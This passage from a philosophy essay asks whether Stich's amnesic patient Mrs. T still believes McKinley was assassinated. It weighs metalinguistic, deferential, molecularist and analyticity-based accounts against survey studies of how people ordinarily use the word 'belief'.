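Newman describes what the child can assent to, but not how a mind could hold a sentence it doesn't understand. The French anthropologist and cognitive scientist Dan Sperber proposes a mechanism in *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs* (1997). He supposes that everyone has a store of representations that they use freely as premises when they reason and act, and he calls the beliefs in this store *intuitive*. People can also represent other representations. If Mary believes that Peter believes the Earth is flat, the words "the Earth is flat" occur in her store, but only inside a larger belief about Peter, so she won't plan a voyage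 on the assumption that they are true.

A belief can support a representation contained in it, as when Mary believes that a teacher she trusts has said something. Sperber calls the supporting part a *validating context* and writes the whole belief as V(R), where V is the context and R is the representation. Someone who holds V(R) as an intuitive belief thereby holds R as a *reflective* belief. She will assert R and agree with others who assert it, even if she never stores R separately.

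One might expect her to simply extract R, as people often do. If a railway clerk tells you that the last Sunday train to Oxford leaves at 11:45, you will probably soon believe this about the train and forget the clerk. Sperber calls the thesis that people always do this "disquotational incontinence", and he has two arguments against it. The older is that reasoning freely with half-understood ideas would be dangerous, because contradictions could slip in unnoticed. He admits that this isn't conclusive, since human minds might be badly designed. The newer is that people can quote sentences whose content they are unable to think.

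To show this, he imagines a girl, Lisa, who has always taken "the Sun" to be the name of a single thing. Her science teacher says that there are millions of suns in the universe. Lisa trusts him, and comes to believe that there are millions of "suns", whatever he means by the word. She can't store the teacher's claim as a separate belief, because she has no concept of a sun. Another child, Bob, hears at Sunday school that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one. He knows each word, but has only the vaguest idea of what they mean together.

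Sperber thinks that these children do believe what their teachers told them, and that we shouldn't hesitate to say that Lisa believes there are millions of suns. She partly understands the sentence and can infer, for instance, that there are many suns, which she couldn't do with a Latin formula she had learned by heart. In a later post on the website Cognition and Culture, *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing*, he gives adult examples. Bill believes that he has a guardian angel and that a budget deficit is bad, but has only a limited commitment to what either belief implies.

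Mrs. T understands less than Lisa but perhaps a little more than someone reciting Latin, since she knows that her sentence is about something that happened to McKinley. On Sperber's theory, she could have an intuitive belief that McKinley was "assassinated", whatever that means. Whether she also has a reflective belief that McKinley was assassinated depends on whether so little understanding is enough.

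The theory fits Stich's version of Mrs. T less well. In his account, her illness only erased sentences, and the one about McKinley has been in her store, without quotation marks, since 1901. Erasing other sentences can't have put quotation marks around it. She might have added them herself when she noticed that she no longer knew what the word meant. Sperber describes something similar in pupils who learn to distinguish weight from mass. For a while they lose their intuitive grasp of weight and have to think about the concept deliberately. But Stich doesn't mention any such change in Mrs. T, and even if she did add a quoted version, the unquoted sentence might still be in her store.

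It doesn't help to say that she believes only tacitly that her sentence is true, the way most people believe there are no kangaroos on Jupiter without having thought about it. A tacit belief isn't in the store, so it can't have another sentence inside it. Sperber's anthropologist colleague Maurice Bloch would see less need for the outer belief. According to Cognition and Culture's *Opacity tasting with Dan and Maurice*, Bloch argued that beliefs people can't make fully explicit may be intuitive, while Sperber thought they require some form of reasoning or trust.

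### Recanati's deferential concepts

The French philosopher François Recanati answered Sperber in "Can We Believe What We Do Not Understand?" (1997) and restated and revised his answer in *Deferential Concepts* (2000). He thinks a person can use a word she doesn't understand and still have an ordinary belief with definite content.

He makes Burge's arthritis patient far more ignorant. In his version, a doctor tells a woman that she has arthritis, and she tells her husband, though she has no idea what arthritis is. The American philosopher Keith Donnellan had suggested that she believes only that she has some ailment *called* "arthritis". This is close to the metalinguistic view of Mrs. T, on which she believes that whatever people call "being assassinated" happened to McKinley.

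Recanati agrees that the woman thinks of her illness through the word, but denies that she has a belief about the word. To explain this, he distinguishes the *character* of an expression, which is the rule for finding out what it stands for, from its content. The character of "I" is that it stands for whoever is speaking. When the patient thinks "I am ill", she is thinking about herself, not about the word "I" or speakers. In the same way, the character of her "arthritis" is that it stands for whatever the doctor calls by that name, which is arthritis. So she and the doctor believe the same thing, though they think of it differently.

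In his 1997 paper, Recanati supposed that people build such concepts with a mental equivalent of quotation marks. He called it the deferential operator and wrote it as Rₓ(s), where s is the word and x is the person or community the thinker relies on. The resulting concept has whatever content s has for x. In the patient's case, x is the doctor and s is "arthritis".

Donnellan's and Recanati's proposals give different results if we imagine that English had developed so that "assassinated" meant *elected*, and that McKinley had died in his bed. The sentence "McKinley was assassinated" would then have been true, although nobody assassinated him. On Donnellan's proposal, Mrs. T believes only that the sentence is true, and that belief would have been true. On Recanati's, her belief would have been false, as would any historian's belief that McKinley was assassinated.

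Such concepts depend on other people. Recanati holds that the chain of deference must end with someone who uses the word without deferring, because if everybody deferred about "elm", the word would not stand for any tree. Mrs. T has plenty of people to defer to, and the chain could even end with Mrs. T herself in 1901, when she still understood the word.

The philosopher Andrew Woodfield objected that people come to understand words gradually, but nobody can remove quotation marks gradually, so a learner would have to jump from one mental symbol to another at some point. The same objection applies in reverse to Mrs. T. She forgot the meaning of "assassinated" little by little, and it is unclear at what stage the quotation marks would have appeared.

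Recanati accepted the point and changed his theory. He now says that a public word is itself a deferential concept as soon as someone acquires it, with no need for quotation marks. As the person learns more, she connects the word with other concepts, such as the ability to recognise what it refers to, and they gradually merge. He admits that he doesn't know how to describe the merging. But the revised theory suits Mrs. T better than Sperber's does, because her illness only had to remove what she had connected with the word, leaving the word itself.

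One problem with Recanati's account is that it makes belief very easy to acquire. In Woodfield's example, a diner who speaks no Czech sees "kachna", the word for duck, on a menu and announces that he will have "kachna" for lunch. On Recanati's account, he has a thought about duck, which is perhaps acceptable, since he knows it is something to eat. But nothing obvious prevents the tourist from treating each of her Hungarian words the same way, and then she believes that the post office closes at four. Recanati would have to accept this or require some minimum understanding, which Mrs. T might also lack. If Mrs. T does believe that McKinley was assassinated, nearly everyone Stich asked was wrong. Recanati could say that they noticed how differently she thinks of assassination and mistook this for a difference in what she believes.

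### The buttons again

When Mrs. T hurried to press the red button, Stich found it hard to deny that she believed McKinley was assassinated. But metalinguistic acceptance is enough to explain what she did:

1. She accepts the sentence "McKinley was assassinated".
2. The experimenters tell her that if McKinley was assassinated, the red button will stop the shocks.
3. The first half of their instruction matches the sentence she accepts, so she concludes that the red button will stop the shocks.
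4. She wants the shocks to stop, so she presses it.

To save Mr. T, Mrs. T has to understand "if" and what the instruction says about the button and the shocks, but she can do it without understanding "McKinley was assassinated", either as she remembers it or as it appears in the instruction. Someone who had learned only that McKinley was "gorped" could save Mr. T in the same way if the instruction used that word.

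The experimenters could test this explanation by changing the words. Suppose the red button works if somebody killed McKinley, and the green one works if he retired to Ohio and died of old age. Someone who believes that McKinley was assassinated should press red as quickly as before, but someone who merely accepts the old sentence can't match it to the new wording and should hesitate or guess.

However, a failure would be ambiguous, because she might just have forgotten the word "killed". To test for this, the experimenters could put a drawing of a man shooting the president above the red button and one of the president waving goodbye from a train above the green. If Mrs. T had lost only her vocabulary, she should still choose correctly. They could also teach her the sentence about gorping and run the original experiment with it. If she did equally well, her success with "assassinated" would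 not be evidence that she understood it.

No single paraphrase would show whether Mrs. T believes what her sentence says. In *Précis of Oratio Obliqua, Oratio Recta* (2003), Recanati points out that John may believe that Peter is an eye doctor without believing that he is an ophthalmologist, though the two words mean the same. So someone can hold a belief and still fail a paraphrase test. Mrs. T could also pass one by rote, if she remembered the sentence "Assassinated people are killed". She would have to succeed with a range of descriptions that she had no chance to memorise.

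She would probably do badly. In her last conversation she didn't know whether McKinley was alive or dead, and that question is nearly a paraphrase test. The metalinguistic explanation predicts both that she presses red when she hears the familiar words and that she is lost when she doesn't. The explanation that she believes McKinley was assassinated predicts only the first. Stich could consistently reply that her state resembles an ordinary belief closely enough for the original experiment but not for the new one. In that case, though, the observers could credit her with the belief only because the experimenters happened to choose her words.

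### Does she know what a true sentence is?

Accepting that a sentence is true presumably requires some idea of truth and of sentences. Newman says that the child must understand "true". But Mrs. T has forgotten what death is, and truth is hardly a simpler idea. If concepts depend on surrounding beliefs, as Stich thinks, she may have lost the concept of truth too. Even if she hasn't, one could imagine a later stage of her illness at which she has lost it but still answers "He was assassinated".

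The conversation suggests that she hasn't reached that stage. She says she used to know things she has now forgotten, so she can tell the difference between knowing and not knowing. The ability to think about what people believe may also be fairly basic. Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, reviews experiments in which one puppet puts chocolate in a cupboard and another moves it while the first is away. Children under four typically say that the first puppet will search where the chocolate really is. But newer studies, which measure where children look instead of asking them, suggest that infants as young as ten months expect others to act on false beliefs. If so, Mrs. T could plausibly have a similar ability, though thinking that a sentence is true takes more than understanding that a puppet is mistaken.

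If a defender drops the concept of truth and holds that Mrs. T accepts her sentence simply by asserting it and using it as a premise, there is little to distinguish acceptance from belief on the narrow causal theory, which explains belief the same way. Recanati can avoid the difficulty more easily. Mrs. T could defer to other people's use of "assassinated" without having thoughts about words, just as a toddler can use "I" correctly without any idea of the rule that it stands for the speaker. But she would then believe what the sentence says.

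### Thompson against new kinds of belief

Thompson argues against inventing a mental state to fit a puzzling case, which philosophers are often tempted to do. He criticises the American philosopher Tamar Gendler, who proposed a state called *alief* to explain why people's automatic reactions conflict with their sincere opinions, as when someone who believes in racial equality shows racial bias in a test. Thompson thinks that ordinary beliefs, some of them implicit, and a few other familiar states can explain such behaviour. If we posit alief, he argues, every new puzzle would justify another state, such as the "celiefs" he imagines for infants and the "deliefs" for people with delusions.

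He requires anyone who proposes a new state to distinguish it clearly from the existing ones, explain why the closest of those is inadequate, and show that the new state explains enough to justify the added complication. He doesn't discuss Mrs. T, but one can require the same of those who say that she accepts her sentence without believing it.

Mrs. T's state does fall awkwardly between two of the categories Thompson keeps, belief and the *subdoxastic* states that Stich had described in 1978. The visual system, for example, uses subdoxastic states to work out how far away things are. People can't report these states and can draw only a narrow range of conclusions from them, whereas they can normally report their beliefs and combine them with almost anything else they believe. Mrs. T can report her sentence, as she could a belief, but she can draw hardly any conclusions from it.

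Still, her case doesn't require a new category. On Newman's view she has an ordinary belief with an unusual subject, a sentence, and everyone has some beliefs about sentences. Thompson's argument is stronger against Sperber, who says that "belief" covers two psychological kinds, as "jade" covers two different minerals. Sperber replies that he adds nothing to the basic design of the mind, because if people have beliefs and can think about representations, they can have beliefs about representations. He argues that his opponents are the ones who need an extra mechanism, one that always turns a belief that a sentence is true into a belief in what it says.

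One could also go further than Thompson and call everything belief. *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition* calls philosophers who do this "lumpers". They include Bendaña and Mandelbaum, who argue that people can hold inconsistent beliefs because they store beliefs in separate fragments. Mrs. T's sentence could then be a belief in a very small fragment. But calling it a belief leaves open whether she believes that McKinley was assassinated or that a certain sentence is true.

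The metalinguistic view answers that question but leaves open what would change the answer. Suppose a nurse taught Mrs. T that people who are assassinated die, and what dying is. At some point Mrs. T would presumably once again believe what her old sentence says, rather than merely accept that it is true, but it is unclear on this view which lesson she would need.

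## Which knowledge, if any, a believer must have

A nurse who wanted to restore Mrs. T's belief would probably start by telling her that assassinated people die, not how long a president's term is. Stich's reason for denying that Mrs. T believes McKinley was assassinated is that she has no idea what an assassination is. This reason concerns one or two pieces of knowledge, not a whole network of beliefs, so the case may support molecularism rather than holism.

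Block gives the example of a molecularist who holds that to chase something is to try to catch it. Anyone with the concept of chasing must then connect it with trying and catching, whatever else they believe about chases. The essential connections needn't form a definition. Rives (2005), in *Concepts: Taking Psychological Explanation Seriously*, mentions the view that the concept of killing includes the condition of causing to die, even if nobody can list all the other conditions. Assassination is a kind of killing, so on this view Mrs. T would need to connect it with death.

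### Quine's challenge

A molecularist has to explain why "Assassinated people die" is essential and "Assassinated presidents have successors" isn't. The traditional answer is that the first sentence is true because of what "assassinated" means, and the second because of the American constitution. Philosophers call truths of meaning *analytic* and all other truths *synthetic*. The American philosopher W. V. Quine attacked this distinction in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951).

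Quine's argument starts from how people test what they believe. As Block explains, an observation supports a statement only in conjunction with many others, including assumptions about the experiment and even about logic and mathematics. When a prediction fails, scientists can give up any of these, and they often have. Quine concluded that experience tests our statements "not individually but only as a corporate body". If so, it is hard to see how meaning alone could protect some of them from revision.

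Suppose surgeons learn to revive people a week after their hearts have stopped, and they revive a senator shot by a gunman. Some reporters write that the assassinated senator never really died. Others insist that he can't have been assassinated, since he is back at work. Have the first reporters learned something new about assassinations, or have they started using the word differently? On views like Quine's, there is no clear difference between a change of belief and a change of meaning, so the question may have no answer.

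The history of philosophy gives some support to these doubts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, philosophers found important words such as "cause" and "knowledge" far harder to analyse than they had expected. Fodor adds that nobody can say what would *make* a statement analytic. He finds no independent reason to accept one old suggestion, that the concept of a bachelor has the concept of being unmarried as a part. In his view, philosophers have long used claims about the parts of concepts to support claims about analyticity, and vice versa.

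Fodor also argued that if one connection is essential, all of them are, because there is no principled line between essential connections and the rest. Block calls this inference a fallacy. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald. Still, Block thinks Quine's challenge is serious and threatens holists too. If a connection can help fix a meaning only by being analytic, and nothing is analytic, then no connections fix meanings.

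The American philosopher Paul Boghossian offers a solution in *Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori* (2020), which distinguishes two senses of "analytic". In the first sense, a statement is analytic if its meaning makes it true with no contribution from the world. In the second, it is analytic if a person can justifiably believe it merely because she understands it. Boghossian thinks Quine was right that no truths are analytic in the first sense, since even "All squares are four-sided" is about squares and not about the word "square". But he thinks some are analytic in the second sense.

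A molecularist about Mrs. T can assume even less. Boghossian (2003) points out in *Epistemic Analyticity* that a person may have to hold a sentence true to mean a certain thing by it, but that this doesn't make the sentence true. The molecularist can therefore claim that having the concept of assassination requires accepting that assassinated people die, and leave open what makes it true that they die. This avoids Quine's objection to truth by meaning alone, but the molecularist must still say which beliefs a thinker needs to have the concept.

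### Peacocke's possession conditions

Christopher Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992) contains the best-known attempt to say this. He proposes that each concept has a *possession condition*, which states what a thinker must do to have it. His condition for the concept of conjunction, which we express with "and", covers three simple inferences:

- from "p" and "q" to "p and q"
- from "p and q" to "p"
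- from "p and q" to "q"

On Peacocke's account, to have the concept, a thinker must find inferences of these forms *primitively compelling*, and must do so because of their form. She finds them compelling without having derived them from anything else, and she needn't think their correctness depends on anything further. On hearing that Mary ate the apple and the pear, for example, she concludes that Mary ate the apple. A logician knows many other truths about conjunction, but he accepts them because of further reasoning, so Peacocke can leave them out of the condition and keep the list short.

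A similar condition for assassination might require a thinker to find it primitively compelling to infer "someone killed x" from "x was assassinated", and then to infer "x died". Mrs. T would fail this condition because she can't say whether an assassinated person dies. We could also state the condition for the sentence "Assassinated people die" instead of the inference, so it needn't matter whether her illness erased a sentence or damaged a rule.

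It is unclear, though, how far Peacocke's method extends beyond logic. In *Postscript*, a later addition to his article on analyticity, Boghossian grants that such accounts have always seemed most plausible for logical words, and perhaps for the technical terms of a theory. He doesn't find them plausible for colours or moral concepts. The concept of death is also a hard case for the method. A four-year-old may say that her grandfather is dead and then ask when he is coming back. If having the concept of death requires inferring that the dead don't return, this child doesn't yet believe that her grandfather is dead, which seems harsh.

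One of Boghossian's examples suggests a test for what a believer doesn't need to know. Most people know that nothing can be red and green all over, but someone could have the concept of red without the concept of green, so having the concept of red can't require this knowledge. Similarly, someone who has only ever heard of kings could have the concept of assassination without the concept of a president, so having the concept of assassination doesn't require knowing facts about presidential terms and successors. But it is hard to imagine someone having the concept of assassination without any concept of death.

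This draws the line where the molecularist wants it, but a follower of Quine will ask how we know that the concept of assassination requires the concept of death. If the answer is that we wouldn't credit someone like Mrs. T with the concept of assassination, we can't also use the requirement to justify our verdict about her. Rives thinks support for the requirement should come from psychology. He argues that the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths can be part of a theory that explains how people think, in which case there could be empirical evidence for it.

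### Speakers who reject obvious truths

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) that a person can understand any truth without accepting it. His main example is "Every vixen is a vixen", which seems as hard to deny as any sentence could be.

Williamson imagines Peter, a native speaker of English who thinks that "Every F is a G" is true only if there is at least one F. Peter also believes a conspiracy theory that foxes don't exist and never did, so he concludes that "Every vixen is a vixen" is false. A second speaker accepts that foxes exist but worries about vagueness. Some distant ancestor of modern foxes was a borderline case of a vixen, so he thinks that "This animal is a vixen" would have been neither true nor false of it. On the logic he favours, "If this animal is a vixen, then it is a vixen" is then also neither true nor false. A general statement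 isn't true if one of its instances isn't, so he refuses to assent to "Every vixen is a vixen".

Both speakers are mistaken, but Williamson thinks their mistakes aren't about English. They use "every" and "vixen" in conversation much as everyone else does, and their friends argue with them instead of explaining the words. Some real philosophers also deny that whoever knows something believes it, and nobody supposes that they don't understand "know". Williamson concludes that someone can understand any truth perfectly well and still reject it.

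If he is right, the same goes for "Assassinated people die". A spiritualist in 1901 might think that nobody dies, because what people call death is only a passage to another world. She would then deny that assassinated people die. But if she has read about the shooting in Buffalo and is horrified by it, surely she believes that McKinley was assassinated.

Unlike Mrs. T, however, the spiritualist knows that other people infer that McKinley is dead, and she can say which of her own views makes her disagree. Williamson relies on such abilities to defend his examples. In a passage Boghossian quotes, he says that an expert who has come to reject a truth still remembers accepting it, expects others to accept it, and can explain to them why she thinks they are wrong. Mrs. T has no objection to the claim that assassinated people die. She remembers that she once knew about such things, but not what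 she knew. So the spiritualist's case shows that a person can believe McKinley was assassinated without accepting that assassinated people die, but not that a person can believe it without any idea that others infer his death from it.

Wright (2023), reviewing the debate between Boghossian and Williamson in *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori*, describes grasp in a way that fits this difference. To grasp a concept is, loosely, to know how to use it properly, and a person can know that without being disposed to use it. For instance, someone who finds the word "Boche" offensive may understand exactly what its users are prepared to infer about Germans and refuse to infer any of it. On this account, the spiritualist grasps the concept of assassination, but Mrs. T doesn't, since she can neither draw the usual conclusions nor say what they are.

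Wright's account seems to fit Mrs. T's case better than a requirement to assent does, though he allows that logical concepts may need a closer tie to practice. But his account doesn't answer Quine, because the spiritualist also knows that people expect an assassinated president to have a successor, and Wright would still have to explain why that expectation isn't part of the proper use of "assassinated".

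### Boghossian's reply

In *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, Boghossian (2020) defends the requirement to assent, at least for logic. He distinguishes two ways someone might stop accepting an inference. She might reject it because of a theory but still find it compelling when she considers it by itself, or she might no longer find it compelling even by itself. Only the second would violate Peacocke's condition.

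His example is Vanna, an expert who comes to think that the inference from "p and q" to "p" fails in quantum mechanics. At first she is as inclined as anyone to accept it, and understands why other people do. Williamson replies that this inclination could fade, as habits do, without any loss of understanding. Boghossian answers that this depends on how it fades. If Vanna came to see nothing to recommend the step from "Mary ate the apple and the pear" to "Mary ate the apple", and thought that people accept it only because society has indoctrinated them, we would have good reason to doubt that she means what we mean by "and".

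Boghossian suspects that the Vanna example is convincing because she is an expert. Otherwise, he argues, there should be an equally convincing example that involves no theory, such as a child who has mastered "and" but refuses to infer that Mary ate the apple, and gives no reason. He thinks it is impossible to describe such a child. Flanagan (2012) argues in *Analyticity and the Deviant Logician* that one can interpret Williamson's philosophers charitably and still say that they have made a trivial mistake about meaning.

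Mrs. T resembles the child much more than she resembles Vanna. She doesn't refuse to infer that McKinley is dead, but she doesn't find the inference compelling either, and no theory of hers explains why. So someone who agrees with Williamson about experts can still deny that Mrs. T has the concept of assassination.

The philosopher Paolo Casalegno described a case that is closer to Mrs. T's. In it, a woman named Mary has a disability that leaves her unable to make any inferences. But she can describe what she sees, and she says things like "The box is red and the book is blue" when they are true. Casalegno thinks we would naturally take her "and" to mean what ours does. If so, a person can understand a word without drawing any of the inferences that philosophers have considered essential to understanding it.

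Boghossian replies that Mary has replaced one ability with another, since she still knows when to apply "and" to what is in front of her. This seems fair, but Mrs. T has no such replacement ability. Mary's counterpart in the McKinley case would be a woman who couldn't infer anything from "He was assassinated" but could pick out the assassinations in a series of newsreels.

Another of Boghossian's replies is less helpful to those who deny that Mrs. T has her belief. He says that his requirements are for *full mastery* of a concept, such as an expert has, and that we might credit someone with possessing a concept even if she fell short of this. Believing that McKinley was assassinated can't require full mastery, because if it did, Burge's patient would have no beliefs about arthritis. So those who deny that Mrs. T has her belief must show that she falls below a standard lower than full mastery,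 such as Burge's minimal competence, which is much less definite.

Boghossian also suggests that there may be several routes to mastering a concept. He compares this with John Searle's theory of names, on which a speaker must associate some of a cluster of descriptions with a name, but no particular one. A molecularist could say the same about assassination. The cluster might include that the victim dies, that the victim is prominent, that the attack is deliberate and that the motive is political. *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* uses the term *strict link* for a requirement that everyone who understands a concept must assent to a particular truth. Williamson's examples count against strict links but not against the cluster view. The spiritualist rejects one member of the cluster and keeps the others, whereas Mrs. T has lost them all. Nobody can say exactly how many members are enough,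 but ordinary concepts such as baldness are vague in the same way.

### What happens if she forgets one thing at a time

Suppose Mrs. T loses five pieces of knowledge, one at a time, and at each stage we ask whether she believes McKinley was assassinated. The table gives the answers the five main views seem to imply. Stich's answers are for an interview, not for the experiment with the buttons.

At the fourth stage Mrs. T has forgotten that assassinated people die, but she knows what death is and still thinks of an assassination as a political attack on somebody important. This state isn't so strange, since McKinley lived for eight days after he was shot, and for much of that time his doctors expected him to recover. She might remember those days and wonder whether he recovered. By the fifth stage she can no longer explain what an assassination is, as in her last conversation.

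| What she has just forgotten | Stich's similarity theory | Fodor's atomism | Deference | Metalinguistic acceptance | Molecularism with a strict link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long a president's term lasts | Yes. Her beliefs are still very like ours. | Yes. She can still recognise assassinations. | Yes. She understands the word without help. | Yes. She understands her sentence. | Yes. Assassination has no essential link to presidential terms. |
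| Who Washington was | Yes. What she has lost is hardly relevant. | Yes. Washington doesn't connect her to assassinations. | Yes. She still understands the word. | Yes. The sentence isn't about Washington. | Yes. Nobody needs to know of Washington to have the concept. |
| That McKinley was president | Yes, but less clearly. She thinks of him differently. | Yes. Her thought still goes back to the same man. | Yes. Other people can tell her who he was. | Yes. On Newman's view she needs to understand only the predicate. | Yes. The concept of assassination is intact. |
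| That assassinated people die | To some extent. An important similarity has gone. | Yes, if she would still recognise an assassination by other signs. | Yes. Others can correct her, as the doctor corrects Burge's patient. | Unclear. She only partly understands the predicate. | No. She has lost the essential link. |
| What death is | No. Her beliefs about assassination are no longer like ours. | No, unless other people's reports still connect her to assassinations. | Probably not. She couldn't understand the correction. | No. She accepts only that the sentence is true. | No. She can't make the link without the concept of death. |

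Stich asked people only about the fifth stage, and almost all these views are compatible with her lacking the belief by then. People's answers are therefore little help in deciding between molecularism and the other views. We also can't learn from them which loss mattered, because by that stage she has lost several things that might be essential to the belief.

The fourth stage is much more informative. If most people said that Mrs. T still believed McKinley was assassinated but had forgotten that it killed him, the link with death couldn't be strictly essential. The molecularist could then appeal to the cluster instead, since Mrs. T still knows that an assassination is a political attack on someone important. If most people said that she had already lost the belief, that would count against the view that deference can make up for this sort of ignorance. Stich would expect people to be less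 sure here than at the fifth stage, and to answer differently in different contexts.

Patients needn't lose their knowledge in the order of the table, and the order of the last two losses matters. Suppose that Mrs. T forgot what death is but still remembered the sentence "Assassinated people die". She could then recite two sentences instead of one, and it would be odd if remembering the second restored the belief expressed by the first. So a molecularist must require her to have the concept of death, not just the right sentence in her head. That concept presumably has its own possession condition, which may require the concept of being alive, whose condition may require yet another concept. If every condition leads to another in this way, the small part of the web that Mrs. T needs could be quite large.

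## Evidence from surveys and from patients who lose word meanings

Nobody seems to have published a survey on whether people think Mrs. T still believes that McKinley was assassinated, either when all she has forgotten about assassinations is that they kill or at the time of her last conversation. The evidence that people deny her the belief is still Stich's remark that nearly everyone he asked did so.

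Suppose Stich asked ten people and they all said no. If a quarter of the population would have said yes, ten people picked at random would all say no about one time in twenty. Stich's acquaintances were also not a random sample.

A better sample might not settle the matter either. In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, Stich contrasts couches with diamonds. You can learn a good deal about what people's concept of a couch covers by asking them which pieces of furniture are couches, but you learn much less by asking which glittering stones are diamonds, because being a diamond depends on facts they may not know. Stich treats belief as more like being a couch. Someone who thinks a belief is a state stored in the brain could say that it is more like being a diamond, and that the public may be wrong about Mrs. T.

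### A test of another of Stich's cases

Stich's predictions about ordinary people have failed at least once. In his story about two politicians nicknamed Ike, Tom, who means Eisenhower, and Dick, a Victorian who means Reginald Angell-James, both say that Ike was some kind of politician who played a lot of golf. Stich expected people to say that the two men have different beliefs. Hewson tested this in *Empirical Evidence Regarding the Folk Psychological Concept of Belief* with 150 people, most of them recruited by email. Some read Stich's own version of the story, and others read one that stressed how alike the two politicians were. Among those who read Stich's version and answered a plain question about whether the beliefs were the same or different, 40 per cent said the same, 37 per cent said different, and 23 per cent gave no clear answer.

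Hewson concludes that the everyday concept of belief is closer to the narrow causal theory than Stich thought. But the reasons people gave fairly well support Stich's view of Mrs. T, because they considered the surrounding beliefs without being told to. Many said they couldn't answer without knowing more about what else Tom and Dick believed. Others called the beliefs different because a Victorian and a modern American would have different ideas about golf.

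Hewson also found that a believer's past matters. In another story, two women look out of their windows and each thinks that Sam is walking past, though one of them is seeing Sam's identical twin, Jim. When both women knew Sam well, 69 per cent of those who got the plain question said that the women had the same belief. When one of the women had never met Sam, and had always known Jim by the name "Sam", only 44 per cent did. Mrs. T's past supports crediting her with the belief, since she used to mean the same thing by her sentence as everyone else. However, the women's histories affected who their beliefs were about, and the doubt about Mrs. T is mostly about what she believes happened to McKinley.

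### Knowing without believing

Most philosophers hold that anyone who knows something also believes it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, doubted that other people agree. They gave passers-by on an American campus a short story and asked them either whether the character knew something or whether the character believed it. Thirty people answered each version.

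| Story | "Knows" | "Believes" |
|---|---|---|
| Kate panics in an exam and writes the right date, thinking that she is guessing | 87% | 37% |
| Ben has read that a bridge is closed, but absent-mindedly drives towards it | 67% | 50% |
| Juliet has seen proof that athletes are good students, but treats them as slow | 63% | 23% |
| Jamie has watched a film about aliens in the plumbing, and screams when a friend turns on the tap | 83% | 30% |
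| Tim explains away every sign of his wife's affair | 87% | 67% |

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel explain these answers with an idea from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle. On this view, to know something is to have a capacity to get it right, and to believe it is to have a tendency to think and act accordingly. Juliet could act on what she has learned about athletes, but she usually doesn't.

Mrs. T can still give the right answer about McKinley, but she has lost nearly every other tendency that goes with believing it. So people might be more willing to say that she *knows* McKinley was assassinated than that she *believes* it. Most philosophers would find this odd, but it fits Stich's quiz show example, where the producer objects that Alice *knows* that E = mc², while in the contrasting story people doubt whether she *believes* it. Stich attributes the difference to context, but some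 of it may come from the change of verb. He would need to ask the same question in both settings to rule that out.

Perhaps Kate lacks confidence. Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2013), in *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)*, argue that belief requires mental assent but knowledge doesn't. One of their characters, Karen, was taught by her parents that the sun goes round the earth. She still thinks so, but she gives the correct answer in her physics exam and gets full marks. Of the participants, 46 per cent said that she knew the earth goes round the sun but didn't believe it.

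Mrs. T doesn't lack conviction. When the questioner asks one last time whether she remembers what happened to McKinley, she answers "Oh, yes." If people deny that she believes he was assassinated, they must have another reason.

### Thick and thin belief

Buckwalter, Rose and Turri think that people use "believe" in two senses (*Belief through thick and thin*, 2013). To believe something *thinly* is just to represent it as true and store it as information. A *thick* belief also requires something more, such as caring about it, saying it openly or acting on it. On this view, Karen would have a thin belief that the earth goes round the sun, but not a thick one.

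They tested this on 329 people recruited online. Only 11 per cent said Karen believed the earth goes round the sun in the original story. When they added a sentence in which she tells her friends she can't deny the evidence, the figure rose to 61 per cent. When they kept the original story but asked whether "at least on some level" Karen *thinks* that the earth goes round the sun, 66 per cent said yes.

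The second change is hard to interpret, because "at least on some level" makes it easy to agree with almost anything. In a follow-up, Buckwalter and colleagues added the same words to the question about knowledge, and 80 per cent said that Karen knew, compared with 47 per cent without them. So the phrase may do more than pick out a special sense of "believe".

More people would probably agree that, at least on some level, Mrs. T thinks that McKinley was assassinated. But this wouldn't show that she has even a thin belief. A thin belief that McKinley was assassinated represents him as having been assassinated, and philosophers disagree about whether her stored sentence still does that. She has much of what makes a belief thick, since she says her sentence openly and the event once shocked her deeply. People hesitate to credit her with the belief, apparently because she lacks something that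 Kate and Karen both have, and the obvious candidate is understanding.

### The delusion studies

The surveys most relevant to Mrs. T are about Capgras syndrome, a delusion in which people insist that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. Yet they often go on living calmly with the supposed impostor. Many philosophers have concluded that these patients don't really believe what they say, or that they are in some state halfway between belief and imagination.

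In *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions*, Rose, Buckwalter and Turri (2014) told 121 Americans about Don, who recovers from a brain injury but says that an impostor has replaced his wife. In one version he refuses to eat or sleep in the same room as her, and in the other he carries on as before. In every condition, between 90 and 100 per cent said that he believed or thought that she was an impostor. Rose and colleagues conclude from further experiments that most people treat frequent assertion as a stronger sign of belief than a long record of contrary behaviour.

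The result holds up well across countries. In *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*, Rose, Machery and colleagues put Don's story to 5,788 people in 22 countries and 17 languages. Of those who passed a comprehension check, 91 per cent ascribed the belief to him when he avoided Katherine, and 80 per cent did when he kept sharing her bed. Only the samples from Iran and from Guangzhou in China were close to evenly divided over the second version. Rose and colleagues propose that people first consider what someone sincerely asserts, and look at the person's other behaviour only if that gives no answer.

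This study, which Stich took part in, is awkward for his own 1983 view. Mrs. T sincerely asserts that McKinley was assassinated whenever anyone asks. If people follow the proposed rule, they should say that she believes it.

The rule can be reconciled with his poll in two ways. First, the rule may apply only to speakers who understand their own words. Don knows what an impostor is, and the story says he has recovered his intelligence and nearly all his other mental skills, so nobody has reason to doubt that he means what he says. Second, the rule ranks words above deeds, but the evidence against Mrs. T is also verbal, since she says she doesn't know what an assassination is. If Don had said he had no idea what an impostor was, the survey might have come out very differently.

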